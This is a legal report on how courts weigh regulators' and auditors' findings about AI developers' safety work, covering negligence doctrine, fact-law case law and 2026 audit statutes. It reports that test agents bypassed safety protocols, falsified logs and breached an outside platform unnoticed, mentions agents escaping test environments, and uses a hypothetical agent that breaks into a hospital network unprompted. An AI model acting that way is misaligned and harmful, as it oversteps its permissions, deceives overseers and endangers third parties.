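# Who decides whether an AI developer met its safety obligations: courts and expert bodies in liability cases

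## How liability claims are decided and what expert bodies examine

Under liability law, someone who suffers harm can recover money from whoever is legally responsible for it. Courts apply this law to AI developers, the companies that train AI models and offer them to others, much as they apply it to carmakers and hospitals.

An expert body may already have examined the developer's safety work before a liability claim reaches court. In this report, an expert body is any regulator, accredited auditor, evaluator, investigator or scientific panel that examines that work outside a lawsuit. If such a body has reached a view on whether the developer met its safety obligations, the court has to decide whether to exclude that view, treat it as final, or give it some weight in between. Lawmakers have only begun to choose among these options, and most of the American AI statutes and bills with audit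 provisions date from 2026.

### One claim from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company rents an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to maintain its network. Without instructions from anyone, the agent breaks into a hospital's records system and corrupts it. A patient receives the wrong drug that night and suffers kidney damage. The patient sues the developer for negligence, the usual claim for harm caused by carelessness.

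In a US court, the patient must first show that the developer owed a duty of care to people like them. The judge decides this as a question of law. The duty is arguable because the patient never dealt with the developer. A judge who finds no duty dismisses the claim before it reaches a jury.

The next element is the standard of care, the level of precaution the law requires. In most negligence cases, this is the care a reasonable company would take in the circumstances, and the judge explains it to the jury in roughly those general terms. The jury then decides whether the developer fell short of that standard, which is called breach. For example, the jury might decide whether the developer should have limited which networks the agent could reach, or whether a reasonable developer would have caught this behavior in testing. A judge can decide breach in the jury's place only when the evidence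 is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could disagree. Most findings by expert bodies bear on breach.

The patient may also claim that the agent was a defective product, which shifts the focus from the developer's conduct to the product itself. For a design defect, many US courts ask whether a feasible alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury usually decides whether the product was defective. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product", while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026.

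Causation requires that the patient would have received the right drug without the breach or defect, and that the harm was not too remote or freakish a result. The jury decides both questions and then sets damages, the money that compensates the patient.

The patient must prove that each of these elements is more likely true than not. If the evidence on any one is evenly balanced, the patient loses. The developer bears the burden of proof only for affirmative defenses, such as a claim that the patient knowingly accepted the risk.

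Most European countries do not use civil juries. A single judge or a panel decides both the law and the facts, often with help from a court-appointed expert, and gives written reasons. The standard of proof also varies by country. English judges decide whether an alleged fact is more likely true than not, while German judges must in principle be convinced that it is true.

### Who examines developers

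The EU AI Office, a public regulator within the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can impose fines. The legal question in an enforcement case is whether the company met its duties under the Act, which is narrower than whether it took reasonable care toward a particular victim.

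Compliance auditors are private firms or nonprofits that check whether a developer has met a list of legal duties. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private AI assessor that a government has designated or licensed. Depending on the statute, it may judge risk as well as compliance. Evaluators such as the nonprofit METR test what models can do and how well safeguards hold. Some work inside the developer's offices, on terms agreed with the developer. Evaluators estimate capability or risk but don't issue legal certificates.

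Incident investigators examine what happened after something has gone wrong. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten members of Congress relied on an independent review published on August 26, 2026. According to the letter, hundreds of OpenAI's internal test agents bypassed safety protocols and manipulated log files to breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI did not know for a week. These findings of fact do not settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, though a jury deciding that question would want to know all of them.

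### Three findings that differ

An expert body that reports favorably on a developer may have found that the developer followed its own published framework, that it has the controls it needs to comply with state law, or that its system is acceptably safe. Journalists tend to call all three safety audits, but the findings have quite different implications for the patient's claim.

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will identify and manage catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Because the developer writes its own framework, it can comply fully by committing to little. Breaking a commitment may be good evidence of carelessness, but a company's internal rules do not set the standard of care.

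Controls are a company's internal procedures for complying with the law. They set out who approves a release, who keeps records and how staff report incidents to senior managers. Their value as evidence of safety depends on what the law requires. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency and reporting, with little substantive restriction on how companies develop or deploy models. A developer could therefore have excellent controls for complying with such laws and still sell a dangerous agent.

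Only a finding that the system is acceptably safe comes close to what the jury must decide on breach or defect. That finding is also the hardest to make, because someone has to choose the tests and decide how much risk is tolerable. In the hospital case, the developer may have run every test its framework called for and kept perfect records. The jury could accept both facts and still conclude that a reasonable developer would have restricted the agent's access to outside networks.

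The state frameworks also differ from most individual lawsuits in scale, because they address catastrophic risk. In Illinois, that means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). One patient with kidney damage is far below that threshold, as is one user whose mental health suffers after months with a chatbot. An audit of catastrophic-risk work may therefore have little to do with the injury in most individual lawsuits.

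### The audit rules so far

California has begun to credential AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 sets up a state registry and, from January 1, 2029, bars anyone outside it from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of IVOs, which the state's Government Operations Agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". Under the same text, no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

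An IVO earns its status through skill in judging risk, but both laws define the audit as an audit of controls. SB 813 also does not require organizations to perform compliance audits to register as IVOs. An IVO's report could therefore be a risk assessment or a compliance check, and a court would have to read it to find out which.

AB 1405 requires a covered audit report to set out its scope, results and limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The auditor also signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the Act's rules, but this does not certify that the system is safe. Under SB 813, the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim in a lawsuit that AI caused harm.

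On September 18, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order moved the deadline for publishing IVO criteria up from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027, and key registry work up to December 1, 2027. Newsom also asked state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether the law should require on-site auditors at frontier labs, outside verification of safety filings, and an emergency "kill switch" for models.

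The agencies responded with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose proposals go well beyond the September laws. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). IVOs would measure developers against a public standard, and their findings would reveal more about safety than a check of internal controls can.

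None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown authority. The pledge it quotes does not mention mandatory audits.

Illinois will require frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on July 6, 2026, as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. New York had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators later removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

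DLA Piper quotes the Illinois statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. Levi and colleagues describe a broader audit that covers the Act's obligations in general, but the quoted words support the narrower reading. The frameworks section obliges a developer to write, publish and follow a framework, so the auditor mostly checks the company against its own commitments. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain each deviation.

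The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. State officials have no express right to see the full version, though an injured person who sues could ask the court to order its disclosure. Such a suit would rest on ordinary liability law because, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act creates no private right of action and only the state attorney general can enforce it.

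The most demanding audit is in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the IVO would verify compliance and assess whether the developer's efforts to reduce catastrophic risk are adequate. Assessing adequacy comes close to deciding whether the system is acceptably safe, at least for catastrophic harm.

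Under the draft, IVOs might also have to issue a supplemental report when unexpected capabilities or major changes to a model cast doubt on an earlier favorable conclusion, and a federal official could order extra audits after a critical incident. These reports and audits matter in litigation because a developer may have changed the model between the last audit and the injury.

Congress has not enacted the draft or any part of it. Its sponsors broke it up, and the frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That bill keeps the idea of licensed independent assessors. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting it by December 1 and might proceed without Obernolte. If it does not pass before the new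 Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### How much weight a finding can carry

Suppose an expert body examined the agent before the hospital incident and concluded that its safeguards were adequate. The law could give that conclusion any of five weights, from weakest to strongest:

1. Excluded: the jury never learns of the finding.
2. Evidence: the jury hears it, along with whatever the patient's own experts have to say against it, and makes up its own mind.
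3. Presumption: the court treats the safeguards as adequate unless the patient produces enough evidence that they were not.
4. Conclusive on one issue: the court must accept that the safeguards were adequate, and the parties may contest only the other issues.
5. Conclusive of the claim: the finding ends the lawsuit in the developer's favor, whatever else the patient could prove.

How much a finding's weight matters depends on which issue the finding addresses. Even if a court accepted an auditor's finding that the developer followed its framework as conclusive, that would hardly weaken the patient's case, because the court would still have to decide whether the developer breached its duty.

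The effect of a conclusive finding also depends on which side it favors, because the patient has to prove every element of negligence. A finding that the developer took reasonable care defeats the whole claim, so the fourth weight then has the same effect as the fifth. A finding that the developer was careless establishes only breach, and the patient must still prove that the carelessness caused the kidney damage and how much the damage is worth.

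## Which parts of the question are fact and which are law

To conclude that a developer met its safety obligations, a court or expert body must answer at least five questions. Courts treat some of them as questions of fact and others as questions of law, and a legislature could let an expert body settle only some of them. A more detailed version of the hospital case helps to separate them.

In this version, an auditor reports in March that the developer followed its own framework. The developer updates the model in May. In June the agent breaks into the hospital's system and deletes records, including a note that one patient has weak kidneys. The patient receives a drug that damages their kidneys and sues the developer, claiming it should have limited the agent's permissions (the systems it could reach and the commands it could run). Those limits would have cost $400,000 a year.

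| Question | In the hospital case | Type |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer do? | Which permissions did the agent have in June, and what testing came before the May update? | Fact |
| How likely was the harm? | What was the yearly probability that the agent would destroy hospital records? | Fact |
| Which precautions existed, and at what cost? | Could the developer have limited the permissions for $400,000 a year? | Fact |
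| What did the law require? | Reasonable care, or something more specific? | Law |
| Did the conduct meet that requirement? | Was it unreasonable to leave the permissions broad? | Mixed |

A finding of fact is a conclusion about what happened, what exists or how likely something was. A question of law is about what a legal rule requires, and judges decide it. A mixed question is whether the established facts satisfy a legal standard. According to *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice* (Nunn, 2021), these labels often determine who decides an issue in the courtroom, how far an appeal court may reconsider it, and how some rules of evidence apply.

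The auditor's March report covers little of the table because the auditor never saw the updated model and, unless the framework included a promise to limit permissions, had no reason to ask what limiting them would cost.

If the auditor had instead certified that the agent's safeguards were "adequate", that one word would have combined the auditor's views on all five questions. A court could not have told from the certificate whether the auditor had measured the risk well, measured it badly, or thought a fairly high risk acceptable.

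### How American courts classify mixed questions

Most American case law on mixed questions comes from appeals, where judges must decide how much to defer to an earlier decision. They decide questions of law afresh (de novo review), but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, so they may have to uphold a finding they doubt. Either standard could apply to a mixed question.

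The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). A bankrupt company needed one group of creditors to approve its reorganization plan, and insiders' votes did not count. The company's owner, an insider, held a $2.76 million claim against it. One of the owner's board members sold that claim for $5,000 to her romantic partner, a retired surgeon, who consented to the plan. U.S. Bank, to which the company owed more than $10 million, objected that the surgeon was also an insider.

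Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, separated three issues. The choice of test for defining an insider was a question of law. The lower court's test asked, in part, whether the parties dealt at arm's length, as strangers would, and the Supreme Court took that test as given. The couple's actions and motives were matters of historical fact, including that they lived in separate homes and managed their money independently. The third issue, a mixed question of law and fact, was whether those facts amounted to an arm's-length sale.

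Kagan held that how an appeal court reviews a mixed question depends on whether answering it "entails primarily legal or factual work". The appeal court should normally decide afresh if the judge has to develop principles that other courts can use, and defer if the judge mostly weighs evidence and decides whom to believe. Answering the arm's-length question took hardly any legal work, so the bankruptcy judge's answer stood.

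The same reasoning separates two findings that an AI auditor might make. If a framework promises two named tests before every release, deciding whether the developer kept the promise takes almost no legal work. Deciding whether an agent had reasonable safeguards against a break-in that nobody ordered takes much more, at least until courts have decided several such cases. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a related point in a concurrence that FindLaw reproduces with the main opinion. If the arm's-length test was wrong for insiders, she wrote, the right test might involve a different balance of legal and factual work, and the Court might then have chosen a different standard of review. How much deference a finding deserves therefore depends on the legal test, which someone has to choose first.

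Whether a question counts as fact or law can also depend on why a court needs to classify it. In some deportation cases, Congress allows courts to review only constitutional claims and "questions of law". *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020) concerned two men who had asked to reopen their cases years after the deadline. The immigration board decided that they had not been diligent enough to deserve an extension, and a federal appeals court called that a factual question it could not review. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that "questions of law" in this statute includes applying a legal standard to undisputed facts. Otherwise, Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned, the board could recite the correct standard, apply it in a way that contradicted settled law, and escape review.

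The U.S. Supreme Court extended that holding in *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024). A father facing deportation had to show that his removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to his seven-year-old son, who had severe asthma. Applying that standard requires close attention to the family's circumstances, but the Court classed this as a mixed question of law and fact, which this statute treats as a reviewable question of law. Courts still could not review the immigration judge's findings that the father was credible and that the boy's asthma was serious.

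A year later, in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), a dispute over veterans' benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a mixed question as mostly factual. The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence on each side of a claim is in "approximate balance". One veteran in the case had seen four doctors. One diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, two ruled it out, and the fourth thought he had it but admitted that others might disagree. The Court held that deciding whether such evidence balances is at most a mixed question, and a mostly factual one, so the reviewing court may correct only clear errors. It contrasted this with probable cause, the standard for police searches and arrests, which comes from the Constitution and requires more legal work. A court faced with two auditors who disagree about an agent's safeguards would do much the same weighing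 as the veterans' board.

The most important of these cases for anyone drafting an AI statute is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). A Salvadoran man sought asylum because a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that the threats did not amount to persecution. The immigration statute makes an agency's "findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable decision-maker would have to disagree. The man argued that this wording protected only findings about what had happened, and that courts could decide whether it was persecution without deferring to the agency. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that courts must also defer to the agency on whether the facts amount to persecution.

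Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson reconciled this with *Guerrero-Lasprilla* and *Wilkinson* by explaining that those cases concerned whether a court could review a mixed question at all, while this one concerned how closely it should review it. No one disputed which legal test defines persecution, and the government agreed that courts decide purely legal questions like that one afresh. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts generally no longer defer to agencies on what statutes mean.

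An AI statute that made an assessor's "findings of fact" conclusive might therefore reach further than its sponsors intended. A developer could cite *Urias-Orellana* to argue that the conclusive findings include the assessor's judgment that its safeguards were reasonable. The precedent would not settle the matter, because the Court relied on a 1992 asylum ruling and on Congress's later amendments to the immigration statute. Immigration judges also hear from the person whose claim they decide, whereas an auditor who reports before an injury has not heard from the person injured. Drafters could avoid the argument by listing the findings they mean to make conclusive, such as test results or the dates of model updates.

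### The British approach

British judges have said more openly that the line between law and fact is partly a choice. The older authority is *Edwards v Bairstow* (1955), a tax case about two men who bought a spinning plant to resell it at a profit. The tax commissioners found that this was not a trading venture. The courts could correct them only for an error of law, and the House of Lords found one. Lord Radcliffe accepted that in many cases reasonable commissioners could decide either way, and that courts should then leave the decision alone. But he reasoned that if the facts allow only one reasonable conclusion and the commissioners reach another, they must have misunderstood the law, even if they stated it correctly.

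The modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Jones (by Caldwell) v First Tier Tribunal* (2013). A man ran in front of a lorry on a main road in 2005, apparently to kill himself. The lorry braked and swerved into a road gritter, severely injuring the gritter's driver, Gareth Jones. A public scheme compensates victims of a "crime of violence", and to qualify, Jones had to show that the dead man had foreseen some harm to others. The tribunal was not satisfied that he had. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision because it thought it highly improbable that anyone could run into fast traffic without foreseeing an accident. The Supreme Court restored the tribunal's decision because what the man foresaw was a question of fact for the tribunal.

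Lord Hope added that courts should take a pragmatic approach to the line between fact and law, to make the best use of tribunals' expertise. Lord Carnwath drew on an earlier judgment in which Lord Hoffmann wrote that some so-called questions of fact are really questions of law on which lawyers think it "inexpedient" for an appeal court to form its own view. Lord Carnwath wrote that the classification depends partly on whether an appeal would help develop the law and on which body knows the field better. He added that a court should give weight to the tribunal's view even when it classes the question as one of law.

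Whether a question is labelled fact or law matters because an error of law exposes a tribunal's decision to challenge, while an error of fact does not necessarily do so (Public Law for Everyone, *Discarding the fig-leaf of analytical reasoning?*, 2017). In *Fact/Law*, Young (2013) calls the distinction "malleable" and says it can open avenues of review as easily as close them.

*Jones* would be hard to extend to private auditors. Carnwath deferred to tribunals because Parliament had entrusted a specialized scheme to them, and they are public bodies that hear evidence. No legislature has given AI auditors the job of deciding what reasonable care requires.

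*Jones* also shows that a finding that looks factual can rest on a legal error. Jones's lawyers pointed to another panel that had awarded compensation on very similar facts. The two panels seemed merely to have weighed similar evidence differently, until the other panel's reasons came to light and showed that it had applied the wrong legal test. It had asked whether the person "should have foreseen" harm, when the law required that he actually foresaw it. An auditor who certifies safeguards as adequate without explaining the standard could make the same kind of mistake, and a court that had to accept the certificate could not correct it.

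### Why breach usually goes to the jury

In an American negligence trial, breach is a mixed question of fact and law, and it normally goes to the jury even when nobody disputes the facts. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought judges should gradually decide more of it themselves. He argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that a judge who has watched many juries decide the same kind of case should eventually be able to state the standard as a rule.

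Holmes put this into practice in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train going at least 60 miles an hour had killed Nathan Goodman at a crossing where a building blocked much of the view, and his widow had won at trial. Holmes, writing for the Court, reversed, holding that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure no train is near must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. He accepted that juries generally decide questions of due care, but thought that courts should lay down a clear standard once and for all.

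The *Goodman* rule lasted seven years, until *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora stopped at a crossing where boxcars on the nearest track blocked his view. He looked and listened, heard nothing, and drove on slowly, and a train struck his truck on the main track. The trial judge followed *Goodman* and ruled for the railroad without letting the jury decide. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out would have been useless or worse, because a train could arrive while Pokora was walking back to the truck. He urged caution in turning standards of behavior into rules of law, especially for situations outside ordinary experience, and limited *Goodman* accordingly.

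Neither decision binds state courts, since both predate the Supreme Court's 1938 ruling that federal courts must follow state law on such matters. But judges usually take Cardozo's approach and leave breach to the jury unless the case is one-sided.

Under Holmes's approach, developers would know what the law requires of them. If a court held that every agent must have only the permissions its task requires, companies could build to that rule and patients would not have to prove the same point in each lawsuit. But AI agents change far faster than railroad crossings did, and a rule that suits the agents of 2026 may be obsolete by the time an appeal court adopts it. A strict limit could also do harm, for example when a network-maintenance agent needs broad access during an outage. Under Cardozo's approach, the jury in the hospital case would hear what this agent was for and what this developer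 knew in May. That approach is better while so few AI injury cases have reached judgment, although Holmes's will become more attractive if the same failures keep recurring.

### Whether law and fact differ in kind

*Goodman* and *Pokora* show a problem with the words lawyers use for breach. Lawyers often call it "a question of fact for the jury", yet a jury that knows everything Pokora did still has to decide whether he should have done something else. The American evidence scholars Pardo and Allen (2017) think this is no accident. In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, first published in 2003, they deny that questions of law and fact differ in what they are about, in how people come to know the answers, or by definition.

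What a statute requires is partly a fact about the world, because a legislature voted on certain words on a certain day. English courts, for example, traditionally treat the content of French law as a matter of fact for expert witnesses to prove, whereas American federal courts have treated the same content as a question of law since 1966.

Pardo and Allen argue that people call a question "law" or "fact" for practical reasons, to settle who should decide it. They identify three influences: the relationship between judge and jury, conventions about what the two words mean, and whether the question has general importance or concerns one specific event. Their account explains breach fairly well. Whether it was careless to give a particular agent particular permissions in a particular month is highly specific, so it goes to the jury and lawyers call it fact. If courts saw the same failure a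 hundred times, a judge might announce a rule, and lawyers would start calling the question law.

The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott had already defended the distinction in a 1998 article, "Questions of Law". Endicott accepts that courts often have to decide whether facts fit a legal description, and argues that this is a question of law only when the law requires one particular answer. This fits *Edwards v Bairstow*, where only one conclusion was reasonable. It also fits Lord Hope's remark in *Jones* that there is only one possible answer to whether recklessly inflicting serious injury is a crime of violence. Endicott also separates the issue of whether something is a question of law from the issue of whether a court should be the one to review it, which the pragmatic judges tend to treat as one.

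A judge has to work through the merits to apply Endicott's test. The judge must consider what reasonable care demands of an agent like this one before deciding whether the law requires one answer about its permissions. The test explains why a judge may take a one-sided case away from the jury, but it is less useful to a legislature that wants to decide in advance which of an auditor's conclusions will bind a court.

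*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law*, a reply to Pardo and Allen, concedes their point as general theory but argues that judges use the terms "fact" and "law" more consistently than the theory suggests. It defines questions of fact, once a case has survived the court's initial screening, as those that call for inductive inferences about the events in dispute, and it treats all other questions as law. The probability that the agent would delete records fits this definition of fact, because people estimate it by reasoning from evidence. Breach fits less well, because jurors can agree on every inference about what happened and still disagree about how much care was enough.

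In *What about the non-legal facts*, Sevelin (2019) objects that the pragmatic account does not help anyone understand the distinction. Sevelin prefers to distinguish legal from non-legal facts, a contrast that matters because courts attach different consequences to each. *Law and Fact in Administration* makes a related argument about administrative law. It finds that a flexible, functional approach has long pushed factfinding to the margins, and it recommends defining "law" more narrowly. This would presumably leave courts with fewer questions that they must decide for themselves.

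Pardo and Allen have the stronger explanation of why breach goes to the jury, but their critics are right that this explanation does not establish who ought to decide. Someone who argues that an auditor's finding should bind the court therefore has to do more than call the finding "factual" and show that the auditor is better placed than a jury to answer that particular question.

### How a probability can decide breach

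A plainly factual finding can settle a mixed question of fact and law. The Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), illustrates this. A barge carrying government flour broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave it unattended. He considered three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into the formula, and there was no jury because this was an admiralty case.

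A precaution usually reduces a risk without removing it, so the modern version compares its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose destroying the hospital's records would cost everyone affected a total of $40 million, and limiting the agent's permissions would cut the yearly probability from 2% to 0.5%. The limit is worth (0.02 − 0.005) × $40 million, or $600,000 a year. It costs $400,000, so omitting it is negligent. If the limit instead cut the probability from 1% to 0.5%, it would be worth $200,000 a year, and omitting it would not be negligent.

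| Yearly probability without the limit | With the limit | Expected loss avoided | Result at a cost of $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | $600,000 | Negligent to omit it |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | $400,000 | Exactly even, so not negligent |
| 1% | 0.5% | $200,000 | Not negligent |

The developer's conduct, the precaution and the law are the same in every row. If a statute required the court to accept an expert body's estimate of 1%, a judge applying the formula would have to rule for the developer, even though the statute left the question of breach to the court. If the estimate were 2%, the judge would have to rule against the developer. The probability that remains after the precaution matters just as much. If limiting permissions would reduce the risk only from 2% to 1.2%, the precaution would be worth $320,000, and the judge would again have to rule for the developer.

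Real juries have more freedom than this because judges do not usually give them the formula. Jurors bound by the 1% figure could still think that a company selling agents with access to hospitals should spend an extra $200,000 to protect patients. But the figure would strongly influence them, and the developer's lawyers would certainly do the multiplication in court.

Legal choices also affect the numbers. The relevant probability is the one a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident, which may differ from an investigator's estimate afterward. The $40 million depends on whose losses the law counts, including whether it counts the income the hospital lost while its systems were down. The $400,000 may or may not include the value customers lose when features stop working because the agent has less access. An expert body that reports a single figure for any of these has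 made legal choices, even if it doesn't mention them.

The probability is also hard to measure. If the agent carries out a million tasks a year, a yearly probability of 1% means roughly one disaster in 100 million tasks, and 2% means one in 50 million. To rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, an evaluator would need about 150 million realistic trials without a failure. In practice, the evaluator would combine far fewer trials with assumptions about how the agent behaves in unfamiliar networks, and another evaluator could reasonably make different ones.

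An honest estimate might therefore be a range, say 1% to 2%. The developer was negligent if the true figure is 2% but not if it is 1%, so a court could accept the range as binding and still have to decide breach. At the midpoint of 1.5%, the precaution is worth exactly what it costs, and the claimant, who has to prove negligence, would lose. An expert body that reported only the midpoint, leaving out its uncertainty, would have decided the case.

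## The view that expert findings should be evidence and nothing more

The simplest way to keep an expert body's estimate from deciding a case is to let the jury disagree with it. On this view, a court admits a finding if it satisfies the ordinary rules of evidence, the other side can challenge it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The finding never binds the court or shifts the burden of proof. American courts already treat most technical standards this way. California adopted the same rule for AI audits in September 2026, although the original bill had a much stronger one.

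### The case against a liability shield

Under the March 26, 2025 version of that bill, SB 813, the attorney general would designate private certifiers for AI models and applications. Anyone sued over harm from a certified system would have an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

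*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for an April 29 hearing, includes an opposition letter from Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people. The letter says courts are "already well-equipped to assess whether a defendant acted reasonably". The association reasoned that if a certifier sets good standards, a developer can already tell the jury that it met them, and a court may adopt them as the standard of care. If the standards are poor, the defense takes away a valid claim. The defense would therefore mostly benefit developers whose certificates are worthless. This argument depends on juries being able to tell sound certificates from worthless ones.

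The California Senate Judiciary Committee called independent review a strong policy aim but thought the bill went much too far. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not sue the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might later help prove intent. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the harshest penalty in the bill was loss of the state's designation.

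The committee's last objection, which would apply even to honest and capable certifiers, was that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex system that works in open-ended environments and keeps changing.

Most of these points concern complete protection and apply less strongly to a rule that an injured person can overcome with evidence. The committee evidently thought so, because it weakened the protection instead of removing it.

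### How SB 813 became a rule of evidence

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed at the April hearing to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used due care. The presumption covered only developers, while the defense had also covered companies that deployed the system and its users. The committee then approved the bill ten to none. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the presumption as part of the May 1 text.

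The presumption was gone from the bill by the version of January 5, 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary of that version listed a new state commission and a set of designated assessors but no presumption. Consumer Attorneys of California was still among the bill's opponents.

By June the bill had changed, and the commission would now write minimum compliance standards, to test whether a system met state law, and advanced safety standards, to test whether it went substantially further. The present clause dates from when the Assembly was considering that version. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), McNerney accepted an amendment making the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit if the audit followed "a standard published under this chapter". A court could have looked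 that standard up, because the bill required the commission to publish each one with its date, the laws it related to and the kinds of system it covered. Consumer Attorneys of California no longer appeared on the list of registered opponents.

On August 24, a week before the final vote, amendments removed the commission and its standards. The clause remained, with "identified" replacing "published", and became section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code.

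### What section 8898.4(b) covers

Read literally, the clause makes relevant only the fact that someone performed an audit, not the result. A judge would normally consider the result relevant too, but the clause does not help either side get it admitted. Jurors who hear only that an audit took place could be misled, because they will probably assume that the developer passed. A patient suing a developer that had failed the audit would want the whole report in evidence.

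California judges can exclude even relevant evidence if it would confuse or mislead the jury, and SB 813 does not change that power.

The clause favors neither side. An audit can help reduce liability under the new law, as a law-firm briefing advises (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026), but a patient could cite the same audit to show that the developer had received a warning and ignored it.

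Software companies worried about the opposite case, in which a developer has no audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that firms would buy audits defensively. The group asked legislators to add that the absence of an audit cannot independently establish negligence, but they did not add it. The Act rules out liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", so a patient can still argue that a reasonable developer would have hired an auditor.

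The Business Software Alliance also complained that nobody could tell which standards counted as "identified", and the enacted text on GovBuddy supports the complaint. It requires working groups to give their views on the "identification of standards". It also requires the Government Operations Agency to "identify and consider" existing standards, including those published by AI companies, when it writes the criteria for IVOs. If the second passage is enough to make a standard "identified", an audit against a developer's own framework could qualify. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs but has no express duty to publish a list of identified standards, though it could settle the matter by publishing one.

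The July wording covered an audit performed "on the system or model". The enacted clause omits those words, a smaller change that may also cause trouble, because a developer could argue that an audit of a different model, or of an earlier version, is relevant under the clause.

These gaps would be serious if an audit created a presumption, but they matter less when it is only evidence, because a judge who reads the clause narrowly can still admit the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence.

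### Why compliance is not a defense

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), by the same Judge Hand who later devised the negligence formula. Two tugs without working radios missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter in harbor, and the coal barges they were towing sank in a gale. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand found these owners liable because reliable sets were cheap and an entire industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. He accepted that an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but held that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

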